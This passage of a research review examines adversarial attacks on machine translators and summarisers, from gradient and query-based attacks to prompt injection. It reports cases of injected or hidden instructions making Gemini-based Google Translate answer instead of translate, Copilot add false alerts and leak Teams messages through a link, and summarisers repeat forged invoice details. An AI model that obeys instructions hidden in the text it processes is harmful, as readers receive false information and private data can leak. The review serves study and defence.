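To test whether the copying was necessary, Wallace and colleagues also built attacks on a Transformer trained on ordinary human translations. Only 8.8% of these attacks also worked on Google's system, which they describe as about half the rate for attacks built on their copy. They don't say which type of attack they used, but the comparison fits malicious nonsense (17.5%) better than flips (22%). All these results are for the services as they were in April 2020. The researchers reported the weaknesses to the three companies.

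### Do attacks carry over between ordinary translators?

Training a copy takes millions of translations, so using a freely available translator as the stand-in would be easier. Sadrizadeh and colleagues did this with TransFool, their untargeted attack. They computed the gradients on Marian and queried the target, mBART50, only to check whether its BLEU score had fallen far enough to stop.

Attacking mBART50 with gradients from a stand-in model succeeded on 70% of sentences for French, 67% for German and 63% for Chinese. Surprisingly, attacking it with its own gradients succeeded less often (61%, 63% and 58%), probably because that attack changed only 8% to 11% of the input tokens, compared with 15% to 17% with the stand-in. The stand-in didn't have to translate into the same language as the model under attack. Attacks using gradients from an English-German model succeeded on about 61% of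 sentences against English-French translators, and those using gradients from an English-French model succeeded on about 65% against English-German translators.

Merkhofer and colleagues found much less transfer in 2022. They built paraphrase attacks on eight translation systems, four into German, two into Czech and two into Chinese, and tried each set on the other seven systems, giving 56 combinations. They counted a combination as successful if the attack damaged the translation more than the input, on average, over 1,418 sentences.

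| Translators used to choose the edits | With a human reference | Without one |
|---|---|---|
| The target itself | 8 of 8 | 8 of 8 |
| One other translator | 16 of 56 | 2 of 56 |
| The seven other translators together | 7 of 8 | 4 of 8 |
| All eight together | 8 of 8 | 7 of 8 |

A real attacker rarely has a human translation of the text, so the right-hand column is more realistic. In that column, attacks chosen using a single other translation system almost never transferred to the target.

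The two studies conflict less than they appear to, because their test conditions differed. TransFool tried about 25 versions of each sentence on the target and stopped when one worked, while Merkhofer and colleagues made a single attempt without feedback. TransFool also used the human reference during its search, and counted an attack as successful if it halved the BLEU score, however much the input had changed. The strict average also hides some individual successes. Without a reference, 35% of the transferred paraphrases still damaged the translation more than they damaged the source, compared with 66% when the edits were chosen on the target itself.

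Merkhofer and colleagues found no pattern that explained which attacks carried over from one translator to another. Attacks on mBART's German translations worked no better than other attacks on its Czech or Chinese ones, even though the same weights produce all three. Choosing edits that hurt several translators at once did help. *A Classification-Guided Approach for Adversarial Attacks against Neural Machine Translation* reports moderate transfer for a different attack, and that the sentences that did the most damage to the first translator were also the most likely to carry over.

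None of these experiments tried to insert a keyword. Transfer should be harder for keywords because both translation models must make the same specific mistake, whereas an awkward sentence can make both fail in different ways.

### Searching by queries alone

An attacker can also skip the stand-in and try many inputs on the target itself. This is slow for a long list of texts but quite possible for one. The greedy version of Seq2Sick that Merkhofer and colleagues tested needed about 300 translations and 35 seconds per sentence, and their own paraphrase attack translated up to 1,000 candidates per sentence. *AdvSumm* overstates the difficulty when it calls this approach infeasible for systems that generate text because every attempt requires the model to run once for each output token.

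Deciding which attempts to build on is harder. Chertkov, Tsymboi and colleagues (2023), in *Translate your gibberish*, solved this problem while looking for strings of seven Russian letters that are not words but that DeepL, Google or Yandex would translate as real English words. There are about 43 billion possible seven-letter strings, and the team limited itself to 1,000 requests per service.

Their program keeps a probability distribution over all the strings. In each round it draws 50 of them, sends them to the translator and shifts the distribution towards the best five. The score to be minimised is

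perplexity of the translation − perplexity of the Russian string

plus a penalty for translations that are very short or contain symbols. A low score means that an unnatural input gave a natural output, and since it can improve gradually, the search has something to follow.

The researchers found many nonsense strings that were translated as words such as "Feelings" or "Knight". Combining seven strings produced whole phrases, including one from DeepL about "the Greetings Department of the Ministry of Foreign Affairs". DeepL failed to translate some of the longer English results back into Russian, and in one case returned nothing.

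Nonsense has no correct translation, so some of these outputs may not be errors. Google translated 11 of its 33 best strings as "Kommersant", a Russian newspaper. All 11 begin with the hard sign, the newspaper's emblem, so the output is less arbitrary than it looks. More importantly, the attacker doesn't choose the word. If the score only measured whether a given keyword appeared, almost all of the 1,000 attempts would probably get the same score, and the program would have no basis for selecting the best five.

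*Text Adversarial Attacks with Dynamic Outputs* (September 2025) describes an attack that needs far fewer requests. The attack first runs a small set of texts through the target system, sorts the texts and their outputs into a few clusters, and trains a classifier to predict the cluster of a new text. It then swaps words for synonyms until the classifier's prediction changes or the text drifts too far from the original, and sends either the best version or the best five to the target.

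The paper applies this to three online translators. With five requests per text, the BLEU scores fell by the following shares:

| Translation | Google | Alibaba | Baidu |
|---|---|---|---|
| English-French | 27% | 49% | 46% |
| English-Chinese | 47% | 64% | 60% |

In the same tests, TransFool used about 18 requests and lowered Google's BLEU score for French by only 21%, compared with 58% in Sadrizadeh and colleagues' own black-box test on mBART50. The texts and settings differed, so the gap doesn't prove that Google's translator was more robust, but a success rate against a downloadable model is a poor predictor of the rate against a commercial one.

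The count of five requests excludes those needed to train the classifier. The paper measures only the loss of BLEU and chrF and the similarity of the inputs, and it doesn't test the method with a chosen word. The method wouldn't be suited to that test, because a classifier that predicts a cluster doesn't show how to reach a particular word. There seems to be no study from 2025 or 2026 that inserts a keyword into a written translation or summary using queries alone.

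### Training a model to write difficult sentences

An attacker can train a language model to write the altered sentences instead of running a new search for each one, as Zogaj and colleagues did in September 2026. Training needs only the translators' output, not their weights, and the trained model can then rewrite sentences without querying a translator. The attack is untargeted, meaning that any drop in translation quality counts as success and the attacker doesn't choose a word that must appear.

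Llama 3.1, a language model, rewrites each sentence to make it harder to translate. Its instructions list idioms, wordplay, ambiguity and nested clauses as possible ways to do this. Two openly available translators, NLLB and a Helsinki model, then translate each rewrite into Italian, and COMET scores the translations.

The training method is a form of reinforcement learning called GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization). The model writes several versions of the same sentence, and each version *i* gets a reward *r*ᵢ. The program compares the versions with one another:

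*A*ᵢ = (*r*ᵢ − average reward) / standard deviation of the rewards

Training makes versions with a positive *A*ᵢ more likely and those with a negative one less likely. The reward is a weighted sum of five terms:

| Term | Weight | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Translation difficulty | 1.0 | 5 × the fall in COMET, limited to between −2 and 2 |
| Similar meaning | 0.8 | 0.5 if the cosine similarity is at least 0.70, otherwise −0.5 |
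| Acceptable English | 0.5 | −1 to 1, from a model trained on linguists' judgements |
| Similar length | 0.4 | Highest at equal length, −2 below half or above double |
| Grammatical errors | 0.2 | 1 − 2 log(1 + number of errors), but at least −2 |

Zogaj and colleagues trained on the English sentences of WMT25, so the results on that test set could partly reflect adaptation to those particular texts. WMT24, which the model had not seen in this training, is the fairer test. These are the average COMET scores over both translators:

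| Test set | Original | Llama without training | Llama after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| WMT25 | 0.63 | 0.64 | 0.48 |
| WMT24 | 0.74 | 0.76 | 0.54 |

The fall was larger on the unseen texts, and on the five test sets from 2019 to 2023 it was between 0.20 and 0.22.

The researchers also trained versions against one translator at a time. The version trained only against NLLB lowered the Helsinki model's score from 0.62 to 0.50, and the version trained only against the Helsinki model lowered NLLB's from 0.63 to 0.55. The damage carried over almost completely to the other translator, unlike in the paraphrase experiments of Merkhofer and colleagues. But the same quality model scored the translations in training and in testing, so some of the apparent transfer could come from sentences that this model underrates.

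Human ratings suggest that much of the damage is real. Ten native German speakers with good English each rated three versions of 30 WMT25 texts on a scale from 1 to 100.

| | Original | Llama without training | Llama after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translation quality | 56.5 | 57.6 | 41.3 |
| Naturalness of the English | 67.1 | 64.4 | 60.0 |
| Grammar of the English | 69.8 | 74.8 | 67.1 |

The effect therefore carried over from Italian to German, but the ratings don't test it on a different translator, because NLLB also produced the German text. The study includes no test on a commercial translator or a large language model.

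The rewrites were somewhat less natural than the originals, which could explain part of the drop in translation quality, but Zogaj and colleagues argue that it doesn't explain all of it. Translation quality fell by 15 points, while naturalness fell by 7 and grammar by less than 3. The rewrites with the worst translations also weren't consistently the least natural.

A similarity of 0.70 does not guarantee the same meaning. Zogaj and colleagues write that semantic faithfulness "is not an explicit objective", and they included the similarity term mainly to keep the model from degenerating into repetitive text. Falling below 0.70 changes the term from 0.5 to −0.5, which subtracts 0.8 points after weighting. A further fall of 0.16 in COMET adds the same 0.8 points, so a change of meaning gives a net gain if it lowers COMET by more than that. The average fall in COMET on WMT24 was 0.20.

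One published rewrite shows the effect. The original accuses a celebrity named Meghan of trying to "flog poshness to the little people", which means selling them luxury. In the rewrite she is "slumming it with the common folk", which means mixing with them. The sentences share a topic and a mocking tone but make different claims. Zogaj and colleagues don't report how similar the final rewrites are to the originals, and they didn't ask the raters whether the rewrites kept the original meaning.

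This matters little for a test set, but more for an attacker who wants to publish a particular message and have it mistranslated, because the rewrite may no longer contain that message.

In principle, the same training could reward the appearance of a keyword instead of a low COMET score. But at the start, hardly any rewrite would make the translator produce the word. If every version of a sentence gets the same keyword reward, that reward has no effect on *A*ᵢ, and the model learns nothing about how to insert the word. An attacker would first need a reward that rises as the keyword becomes more likely, but a translator's finished text doesn't show how likely the keyword was.

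## What changes when the translator or summariser follows instructions?

If a translator or summariser is a language model that follows instructions, an attacker can simply put a request for the chosen word into the source text. This is called prompt injection, a term the programmer Simon Willison coined in 2022, according to Gibney's *An Invisible HTML Payload Silently Hijacked Every Email Summarizer Run*.

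### One stream for the instruction and the text

A dedicated translator needs no instruction, because it has learned only one task. The probability of each output token depends only on the source text *x* and the output so far:

*p*(*y*ₜ | *x*, *y*₁, …, *y*ₜ₋₁)

A general-purpose language model can do many tasks, so the operator has to state which one he wants. His program puts an instruction *u* in front of the source text and passes both to the model as a single sequence:

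*p*(*y*ₜ | *u*, *x*, *y*₁, …, *y*ₜ₋₁)

The model has to infer from the tokens where *u* ends and *x* begins. Many systems put special markers between the two, but the markers are also tokens, and the model has only learned to treat the text after them as material to translate or summarise. A request inside *x* can therefore affect the output in the same way as the operator's instruction.

A dedicated translator would translate the request. Suppose an English text contains a request to mention an arrest. Both a faithful German translation of that request and the output of a model that follows it would contain the German word for "arrest", so the usual test for keyword attacks can't tell these cases apart. The dictionary check of Wu and colleagues wouldn't help, since it would reject both as invalid. Experiments on prompt injection therefore usually check whether the model did something other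 than the task it was given.

### How it compares with a gradient attack

An attacker using Seq2Sick needs the model's weights, some programming skill and computing time for every sentence, while one who injects an instruction needs none of these. The same injected wording can also work against many systems, whereas most of the word flips that Wallace and colleagues built on copies of commercial translators failed on the real services.

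An attacker can also use an instruction to request a whole sentence, a link or a tone of voice, or to tell the model to leave out a fact. Seq2Sick, by comparison, got three keywords into fewer than half of its summaries and had no control over the other words. But if the model ignores the instruction, the attacker can only try another wording.

Gradient attacks leave odd words in the source, which a reader may take for mistakes. A sentence addressed to a machine is far more conspicuous, so attackers usually hide it. This is easiest in web pages, emails and PDF files, where the text people see can differ from the text the program extracts.

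### Do larger models obey more?

Sun and Miceli-Barone (2024), in *Scaling Behavior of Machine Translation with Large Language Models under Prompt Injection*, tested how a model's size affects whether it follows instructions in text it should translate. They translated the 817 English questions of TruthfulQA, a test of factual knowledge, into German, French, Romanian and Russian. They then put a sentence before each question, in the same language, that told the model to answer the question instead of translating it.

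BLEU was a poor measure of success. For a question about films banned in Australia, a good translation scored 23 and an answer scored 39, because the answer shared more words with the reference. Sun and Miceli-Barone therefore counted how many outputs ended with a question mark. This measure is also crude. Some outputs were blank, which counted as failures to translate, and others repeated the question untranslated, which counted as successes.

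GPT-3 and InstructGPT, two families of OpenAI models, came in four sizes from 350 million to 175 billion weights. Accuracy generally rose with size when the added sentence was absent. When it was present, accuracy from English into German and French peaked at the second or third size and then fell sharply, so the largest models were among the worst at sticking to translation. Two later OpenAI models of the same size as the largest reversed this trend. With Meta's Llama 2, accuracy fell with size when the prompt contained no sample translation, but adding one prevented this.

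Size therefore doesn't reliably predict whether a model follows instructions, though these models are several generations old. The source language seemed to have a more consistent effect. The table shows accuracy for each translation direction, averaged over all the models tested.

| Direction | Plain question | With injected instruction | Fall in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| German to English | 90.4% | 62.9% | 27.5 |
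| English to German | 73.1% | 48.6% | 24.5 |
| French to English | 92.6% | 73.4% | 19.2 |
| English to French | 73.9% | 54.5% | 19.4 |

Sun and Miceli-Barone conclude that models are more easily distracted by English, the language they know best. But the instruction lowered accuracy by about as much in either translation direction. Most of the difference between directions already existed for plain questions, which the models often failed to translate from English even without an instruction to answer them.

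The averages for the two directions also cover different models, because T5 and FLAN-T5 translated only from English. This can't fully explain the gap, since neither model was tested on Russian, and accuracy on plain questions in that language was still 90.3% into English and 70.8% from English.

### Dedicated systems in the WMT24 test

The same two researchers ran a larger test at WMT24, the 2024 edition of an annual translation competition. Miceli-Barone and Sun (2024), in *A test suite of prompt injection attacks for LLM-based machine translation*, tested 40 systems with the TruthfulQA questions and five kinds of injection:

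- A direct instruction tells the system to answer the question instead of translating it.
- A task switch imitates a finished translation and then sets a new task, so that the operator's instruction seems to apply only to the first part.
- A task switch with an example also includes a question that already has an answer.
- The last two are the same task switches in JSON, a data format that programs use to label pieces of text.

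GPT-4o mini classified each output as a translation, an answer or neither. In the table, the first number is the percentage of translations and the second is the percentage of answers. "Other entries" are competition systems whose design is either different, such as encoder-decoder models, or unknown.

| Input | General-purpose language models | Language models fine-tuned to translate | Other entries | Online services |
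|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain question | 92 / 6 | 93 / 6 | 62 / 6 | 91 / 7 |
| Direct instruction | 48 / 46 | 65 / 26 | 40 / 22 | 76 / 14 |
| Task switch | 44 / 39 | 52 / 31 | 18 / 30 | 49 / 32 |
| Task switch with example | 36 / 36 | 52 / 27 | 17 / 23 | 51 / 28 |
| JSON task switch | 67 / 13 | 76 / 10 | 25 / 13 | 78 / 6 |
| JSON task switch with example | 47 / 22 | 76 / 10 | 23 / 14 | 77 / 6 |

The direct instruction worked best against general-purpose models, which answered 46% of the questions even though their prompts contained four sample translations. Fine-tuning a language model to translate reduced this share to 26%.

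Miceli-Barone and Sun describe the online services as strikingly robust, which is true for the direct instruction, but the fine-tuned language models did about as well on the other four attacks. The services took part anonymously, so their results can't be linked to a particular design.

The other entries have the lowest share of translations in every row, but they were poor at translating these questions even without an attack. The direct instruction raised their share of answers from 6% to 22%, a smaller rise than for either group of language models. The task switches mostly produced outputs that were neither translations nor answers. A task switch mixes two languages in one input, which may never have occurred in a dedicated translator's training data, so these outputs may have little to do with following instructions.

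It is less clear why the other entries answered any questions. A model that has learned only to translate should not tend to answer them. Some of the systems of unknown design may contain a language model, or the judge may have made mistakes. The judge also labelled 6% of the outputs for plain questions as answers. Since Miceli-Barone and Sun report one average for all 16 systems, readers can't separate the results of the encoder-decoder models from the rest.

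In all four groups, the judge found more genuine translations with the JSON attacks than with the corresponding plain task switch. The paper nevertheless claims that the JSON attacks confused the systems completely, because BLEU was lowest there. BLEU may have been low because the reference translations keep the JSON labels in English, so a system that translates the labels loses points.

The earlier finding about English doesn't hold for all systems. In the Czech-Ukrainian and Japanese-Chinese tests, the researchers tried each attack in both the normal source language and English. General-purpose models answered 23 points less often when the direct instruction was in English, while the online services generally did worse with English task switches.

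### Is it the architecture or the training?

An encoder-decoder design doesn't by itself protect a model from prompt injection. T5 is an encoder-decoder model that performs several tasks, and a few words at the start of its input specify which one, so it too receives the task and the text in one stream. FLAN-T5 is a version trained to follow instructions. Both could in principle follow an instruction in the source text.

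Sun and Miceli-Barone found no clear relation between size and accuracy for these two models. The sharpest drop in accuracy, on English to German, happened because the models produced blank outputs rather than following instructions and answering.

The researchers translated their test set's questions with mBART-50, an encoder-decoder model trained only for translation, because they expected it not to answer the questions. That is reasonable given its training, but they didn't test the model with the injected instructions. No published test seems to compare how two models with the same architecture respond to injected text when only one has been trained to follow instructions.

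### Hidden text in web pages

Verma and Yadav (2025), in *Decoding Latent Attack Surfaces in LLMs*, tested hidden instructions on summarisers. They built 282 web pages, half clean and half with an instruction hidden from visitors in the HTML. For each page, they gave the model both the full code and the visible text and asked for a one-paragraph summary. They then read the summaries to see whether the hidden instructions had worked.

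The attack worked on 41 of 140 pages (29%) with Meta's Llama 4 Scout and on 22 of 140 (16%) with Google's Gemma 9B. In one case, an instruction to imitate a pirate turned a neutral summary of customer reviews into pirate talk.

The researchers used eight hiding places, but all the successes came from four of them:

| Hiding place | Llama 4 Scout | Gemma 9B |
|---|---|---|
| Page description for search engines | 17 | 6 |
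| Comment in the code | 12 | 7 |
| Fully transparent text | 10 | 9 |
| Script element | 2 | 0 |

The researchers picked one hiding place at random for the instruction on each page. If the draw came out even, each hiding place was used on about 17 or 18 pages, and instructions in the page description worked almost every time with Llama. The 29% average would then reflect the mix of hiding places more than the risk from the most effective one. Llama read the page description as part of the code, so a summariser that receives only the visible text would not receive an instruction placed there.

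Verma and Yadav also compared the summaries of the clean and altered versions of each page. The average cosine similarity was 0.70 for Llama and 0.69 for Gemma, although the attack succeeded almost twice as often on Llama. These scores evidently reflect something other than the attack, probably ordinary variation between two summaries of the same page. The researchers don't report how similar two summaries of the same clean page would be.

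The pages were also artificial. The customer reviews, for example, were meaningless business jargon. An instruction may stand out more on such a page than on one with real content, so the success rates may not apply to ordinary websites.

### Google Translate answers back

Google moved its translation service to its Gemini language models in December 2025. In early February 2026, a Tumblr user found that the service would sometimes answer questions in the source text. According to The Decoder's *The new Gemini-based Google Translate can be hacked with simple words*, the method was to enter a question in a language such as Chinese and add a request in English to answer it. Other users got the service to write instructions for making drugs and malware.

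The most detailed first-hand account is a LessWrong forum post, *Prompt injection in Google Translate reveals base model behaviors behind task-specific fine-tuning*. Its author reproduced the behaviour, but some of the tests worked only about half the time. They ran all the tests on one day from one location.

The problem affected only the new Advanced mode. Android Authority's *People are getting Google Translate to chat instead of translate* (2026) recommended switching to Classic mode to avoid it, and added that it seemed to occur only with certain languages. Android Central's *Google Translate’s latest upgrade surprised everyone by turning into a chatbot* also says the older Classic mode was unaffected.

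None of these reports says what kind of model Classic mode uses. Google's translator was an encoder-decoder model for years, so Classic may still be one, but Google doesn't seem to have confirmed this. The contrast between the modes fits the idea that a system trained only to translate doesn't follow instructions in the text, but it doesn't prove it, because the modes may differ in other ways, such as how they filter their input.

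It is also unclear whether Google has fixed the fault. The company had not commented by 9 February, according to Android Authority, and it seems not to have announced a fix since. The LessWrong post's author considered reporting the behaviour to Google, but the company's reward programme for AI bugs excludes prompt injection.

In these tests, the person who typed the injection also read the result, so nobody was deceived. The danger would be greater if an injection in a web page changed the page's translation for every visitor. The LessWrong author did not test website or document translation, or the interface that other programs use, so the post doesn't show whether such an attack would work.

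### Misled email summaries

An email summary is a better target because the attacker writes the email and somebody else reads the summary. The security company Permiso tested this on Microsoft Copilot, an assistant built into Microsoft's office software. Permiso's March 2026 report, *CO-PILOT, DISENGAGE AUTOPHISH*, describes emails with an added instruction to end the summary with a false security alert and a link.

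The result depended on where the user asked for the summary. The "Summarize" button in Outlook, Microsoft's email program, refused to summarise a short test email with an obvious injection. With longer and more natural emails, it usually produced a normal summary but sometimes included traces of the injected text. The Copilot chat pane in Outlook mostly did not follow the injected instructions, though it did in some email clients. Copilot in Teams, Microsoft's chat program, was the most likely to write a normal summary and add the attacker's text.

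In some tests, the attack also made Copilot look up recent Teams messages and put their content into the attacker's link, so a click could have sent private information to the attacker. Editing a sentence could not make a dedicated summariser do this, because it has no access to other messages.

The attack worked, but Permiso gives no success rates. Permiso reported the problem on 23 January. Microsoft reproduced it five days later and finished distributing a patch on 11 March. The public vulnerability record, GCVE's *CVE-2026-26133* (2026), includes a US government assessment from 16 March that lists no exploitation.

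Gibney, a researcher at the security company Forcepoint, published a more controlled test in August 2026. He built his own summariser for Outlook using Claude Haiku 4.5 and deliberately left out the usual safeguards. The test email had 537 visible characters and 472 hidden ones. The hidden text contained a false date and invoice amount, and an instruction to the model not to mention the hidden notice.

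| Content of the summary | Clean email | Altered email |
|---|---|---|
| False amount of €46,200 | 0 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| False date and time | 0 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Name of a person in the visible text | 10 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| Deadline in the visible text | 10 of 10 | 0 of 10 |

None of the summaries hinted at the contradiction. The perfect score is little more evidence than a single success, because Gibney set the model's temperature to zero, which removes most of the randomness from its choice of words. He also used only one email and one model, and notes that the test doesn't separate the effect of the hidden text from that of the instruction.

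*Fake Email Thread Tricks AI Summarizer Without Hidden Text* (Ahmed, 2026) describes a September follow-up in which Forcepoint tested the effect of the text's placement separately from that of an instruction. Forcepoint built six emails, each containing a forged second message with a sender and date, as if it belonged to the same thread. The forged message was in plain view, below 30 blank lines or hidden, and each version came with and without an instruction to the model.

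A Japanese news report by 三村 (2026), *AIメール要約は隠しテキストなしでも偽情報に誘導可能*, describes a test in which a false date and amount from a forged message appeared in all 60 email summaries, even when the message was visible and contained no instruction (the true amount was €8,650). In the three versions with an instruction, the summaries also omitted all four correct facts that the researchers had chosen to check.

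The false details therefore appeared in the summary even without the instruction, though the instruction helped keep the true ones out. When the forged message is visible, the summary doesn't misreport the text, because the email does contain the false amount. The same is true of many keyword attacks, where the altered input contains the target word's meaning. In the email case, the model failed to flag the message as suspicious or report that two amounts conflicted, and a human reader in a hurry might make the same mistake.

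A dedicated summariser such as BART might treat the forged message as genuine too, because the attack doesn't require the model to follow instructions. It might also copy hidden text into its summary if the program passes that text along as part of the email, but Forcepoint tested neither possibility.

### Hidden instructions in court

In July 2026, Matthew Elliott, who was representing himself in a Connecticut lawsuit, filed a motion with instructions in tiny white type for any AI model reviewing the document. The model was to agree with him and work towards reversing a clerk's decision against him.

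The hidden text had no effect on any ruling because the court doesn't use AI to review filings, the judge wrote in the decision of 6 August, which Berman (2026) quotes at length in *Court Sanction for Plaintiff’s Use of Prompt-Injection*. The court had found the text because of unusual white space on the page. Elliott said he had wanted to audit the court's AI systems, but the judge did not find this credible. Elliott may continue his lawsuit but has to file on paper.

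Bush and Gray (2026), in *AI Prompt-Injection Hacking Creates Emerging Legal Risks*, say this is apparently the first US decision to punish a prompt injection aimed at a court. The case doesn't show whether the wording would have worked, because no model read the motion for the court.

For 404 Media's *Person Hides Prompt Injection in Legal Filing*, reporters gave the motion to ChatGPT and asked for a ruling, and it ruled against Elliott. When they asked about a prompt injection, ChatGPT replied that it had noticed the text and ignored it. The ruling is evidence that the injection failed in that one run, but ChatGPT's explanation is weaker evidence because it came only after the reporters had mentioned a prompt injection.

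A similar attempt in Brazil earlier in the year did reach an AI system. The hidden text was an instruction to examine the case only superficially, but the court's software flagged it and the lawyers were fined about $16,000, according to Tom's Hardware's *Brazilian lawyers busted for attempting to manipulate court's AI with prompt injection*. Other models might have missed it. Masnick and Moody report in *Prompt injection stories* that when lawyers tested hidden instructions on several AI models, some quickly caught them and others did not.

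## What makes a system harder or easier to attack?

Cheng and colleagues consider encoder-decoder models more robust than image classifiers because their input is discrete and their possible outputs are nearly unlimited. For the comparison, they relied on earlier work in which targeted attacks on images succeeded almost every time with invisible changes, and didn't attack a classifier themselves.

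A text translator has both properties, so we can't tell from attacks on text which one matters. Speech translation separates the two because its input is continuous, like an image, but its output is still text.

### When the input is sound

The attack in *Exploiting Vulnerabilities in Speech Translation Systems through Targeted Adversarial Attacks* aims for a whole sentence, which should be harder than a keyword. The researchers chose five hostile sentences, such as "Are you insane?". With access to the model's weights, they add a disturbance *δ* to a recording *x* and adjust it to minimise

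*L*(*δ*) = −Σₘ log *p*(target token *m* | *x* + *δ*, earlier output tokens)

If the attacker wants the sentence in several languages, the program adds up the losses for all of them. It limits the strength of the disturbance to *ε* and keeps only frequencies between 1 and 4 kHz. It doesn't need Seq2Sick's projection step, because any sound wave is a valid input.

The researchers attacked four versions of Seamless, using 12 recordings and the five target sentences, which gives 60 attacks for each model and strength. These are the success rates for translation into English:

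| Model | *ε* = 0.01 | *ε* = 0.1 | *ε* = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seamless Large | 53% | 87% | 98% |
| Seamless Medium | 73% | 95% | 100% |
| Seamless M4T v2 | 42% | 90% | 95% |
| Seamless Expressive | 60% | 82% | 92% |

The success test is rather lenient. ChatGPT wrote six paraphrases of each target, and an attack succeeds if its output is at least as similar to the target as the least similar paraphrase. In one set of ten attacks on German output at the weakest setting, five succeeded although the average similarity over all ten was 0.23. Unless the failures had negative scores, those five averaged at most 0.47. For comparison, "Have you no shame?" scores 0.56 against "Shame on you". The leniency matters less for English at the two stronger settings, where average similarity was between 0.78 and 0.99.

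The researchers' own measurements don't support their claim that the disturbances are imperceptible. On PESQ, an automatic score for speech quality with a maximum of about 4.5, altered recordings for Seamless Large scored 2.37 at the weakest setting, 1.41 at the middle one and 1.14 at the strongest. A score of 1.41 means the sound is clearly degraded. Random noise of the same strength scored slightly higher at the two weaker settings, with 2.66 and 1.45. Twenty listeners also rated the recordings, and the researchers conclude that most disturbances at the middle setting did not significantly affect how people perceived the content, which is a much weaker claim than that people couldn't hear them.

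In a second attack, the researchers generated music that the model translates as the target sentence. Music without words has no correct translation, so any sentence in the output is an error, and this judgement doesn't depend on the label-preserving assumption. The attack produced the English target in 9 or 10 of 10 attempts on each version of Seamless, and in 7 of 10 on Canary, a translator from NVIDIA. When the researchers played the music through a loudspeaker half a metre from a microphone or phone, it worked in 42% to 78% of attempts, depending on the model, device and language.

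A nearly unlimited output space is therefore weak protection when the input is continuous. It may still help somewhat, since the quietest disturbances often failed and even those were audible. Seamless also accepts text, so attacking it through both kinds of input would have isolated the effect of discrete words, but the researchers did not try this.

The experiments also suggest that an attack on a multilingual model can work in output languages it wasn't built for. At the middle setting, a disturbance built only for English output produced the target's meaning in Italian in 14 of 60 cases and in Spanish in 22. These numbers rose to 53 and 55 when the researchers built the disturbance for English, Mandarin, German and French together. They attribute this to the model's shared representation of meaning across languages.

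### LSTM or Transformer?

Seq2Sick's success rate for one keyword was 17% lower on a Transformer that read pieces of words than on the older LSTM, but that test changed both the architecture and the tokens. Wu and colleagues provide a better comparison because they trained both translators on the same 31 million sentence pairs and used pieces of words for both. Their attacks had to remove a word's translation without changing that word in the source.

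| Attack | LSTM | Transformer |
|---|---|---|
| Random replacement | 14.85% | 10.60% |
| WTextFooler | 45.05% | 32.79% |
| Targeted Flips | 33.85% | 34.47% |
| Seq2Sick, reversed | 57.68% | 47.19% |
| TWGA | 82.82% | 72.91% |

The Transformer was harder to attack than the LSTM in four of the five cases, but it was also a much better translator, with a BLEU score of 38.66 against 27.49. Random replacement, which involves no search, succeeded 1.4 times as often on the LSTM as on the Transformer, while TWGA succeeded only 1.14 times as often. Much of the gap may therefore reflect better translation overall rather than special resistance to gradient search. The two test sets also differ slightly, because each contains only words that its model originally translated correctly. Removing a word is also a different task from inserting one.

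The translation models in *On Evaluation of Adversarial Perturbations for Sequence-to-Sequence Models* were closer in quality, with the Transformers scoring at most two chrF points (out of 100) above the LSTMs on unaltered text. The table shows how much of its chrF score each model lost when the attack changed three words or pieces of words, averaged over Czech, German and French.

| Replacement | LSTM, whole words | Transformer, whole words | LSTM, pieces | Transformer, pieces |
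|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anything in the vocabulary | 25.5% | 25.0% | 26.3% | 24.8% |
| One of ten nearest neighbours | 15.3% | 19.8% | 16.1% | 18.7% |
| Letters swapped | 24.2% | 22.2% | 19.2% | 17.7% |

The LSTMs were more robust to the nearest-neighbour attack and the Transformers to swapped letters, so neither architecture is more robust to every attack. Splitting words into pieces reduced the damage from swapped letters by about five points for both architectures, but made no consistent difference to the other two attacks. A model with a whole-word vocabulary turns every misspelling into the same "unknown" marker, while one that reads pieces can still recognise part of the word. Seq2Sick replaces words rather than misspelling them, so word pieces alone probably don't explain why it succeeds less often on the Transformer.

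### Size and pretraining

Newer models handle accidental errors much better. In *Did Translation Models Get More Robust Without Anyone Even Noticing?*, Peters and Martins (2024) found that recent multilingual translators and large language models were far more robust than earlier systems to many kinds of noise, such as spelling errors and abbreviations, even when the systems performed similarly on clean text. The language models also did better on social media posts. None of the open language models they tested had been trained with techniques meant to increase robustness.

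Comparing systems at equal quality matters because a better translator will usually score higher on noisy text too. In *On the use of BERT for Neural Machine Translation* (2019), most translators built on BERT, a pretrained language model, scored higher than the baseline on noisy input, but they were also slightly better in general. When the researchers instead measured how much noise lowered each system's chrF score, pretraining helped a little with character errors and not at all with unknown tokens.

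Accidental noise is also a much weaker test than a search for the worst change. Some forms of robustness might even help an attacker. In *Language Models are Good Translators* (2021), a translator built as a single language model coped better than an ordinary Transformer when words were missing from the source. To do so, a model has to guess the missing content from context. This helps when the guess is right, but the summariser in Seq2Sick also seems to have relied on context when it wrote "arrest" after "police", although the source mentioned no arrest.

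The Seamless results are more direct evidence because they come from a targeted attack. Seamless Medium was easier to attack than the larger Seamless Large at all three strengths. This only hints that larger models are harder to attack, because each setting had just 60 attacks and the models differ in other ways. With injected instructions, larger models were sometimes easier to attack, as with the older GPT-3 and InstructGPT models.

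### Translating computer code

Wu, Li and colleagues (2025), a different team from the one behind TWGA, tested models that translate code from one programming language into another. Their paper, *SoK*, compares six large language models, including GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4, with older, smaller Transformers trained for code tasks.

One benchmark rewrites Java and Python programs without changing what they do, for example by replacing one kind of loop with another. A translation counts as correct if it passes a set of tests. The loss is 1 − *P*′/*P*, where *P* is the share of correct translations before the rewriting and *P*′ is the share afterwards. The language models generally lost less than the older models. The main exception was Qwen3, which lost 38% on Python-to-Java translation, largely because its output did not follow the format the tests required.

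The other benchmark, for Java and C#, measures the loss in BLEU. When the attack deleted part of the program, the language models lost 26% to 51%, compared with 56% for the older models. Under two attacks that rearrange the program's structure, the language models lost 34% to 72%, while the older models lost 83% and 85%. The older models did better when the attack changed function signatures, which give a function's name and inputs.

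The first benchmark is much better evidence because its rewritten programs still do the same thing, so a translation that fails the tests is a real error. Deleting part of a program changes what a correct translation looks like, so the drop in BLEU partly comes from faithful translations of the altered code. Altered sentences have the same problem. The researchers also took the older models' results from earlier papers instead of rerunning those models on the same 200 examples.

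Newer models were not more robust on every task. In the same study, when the task was to find security flaws in code, attacks affected one of the older Transformers less than they affected five of the six language models.

### Training on altered inputs

The most direct defence is adversarial training, which adds altered inputs to the training data and pairs them with the original correct outputs. Michel and colleagues used the loss

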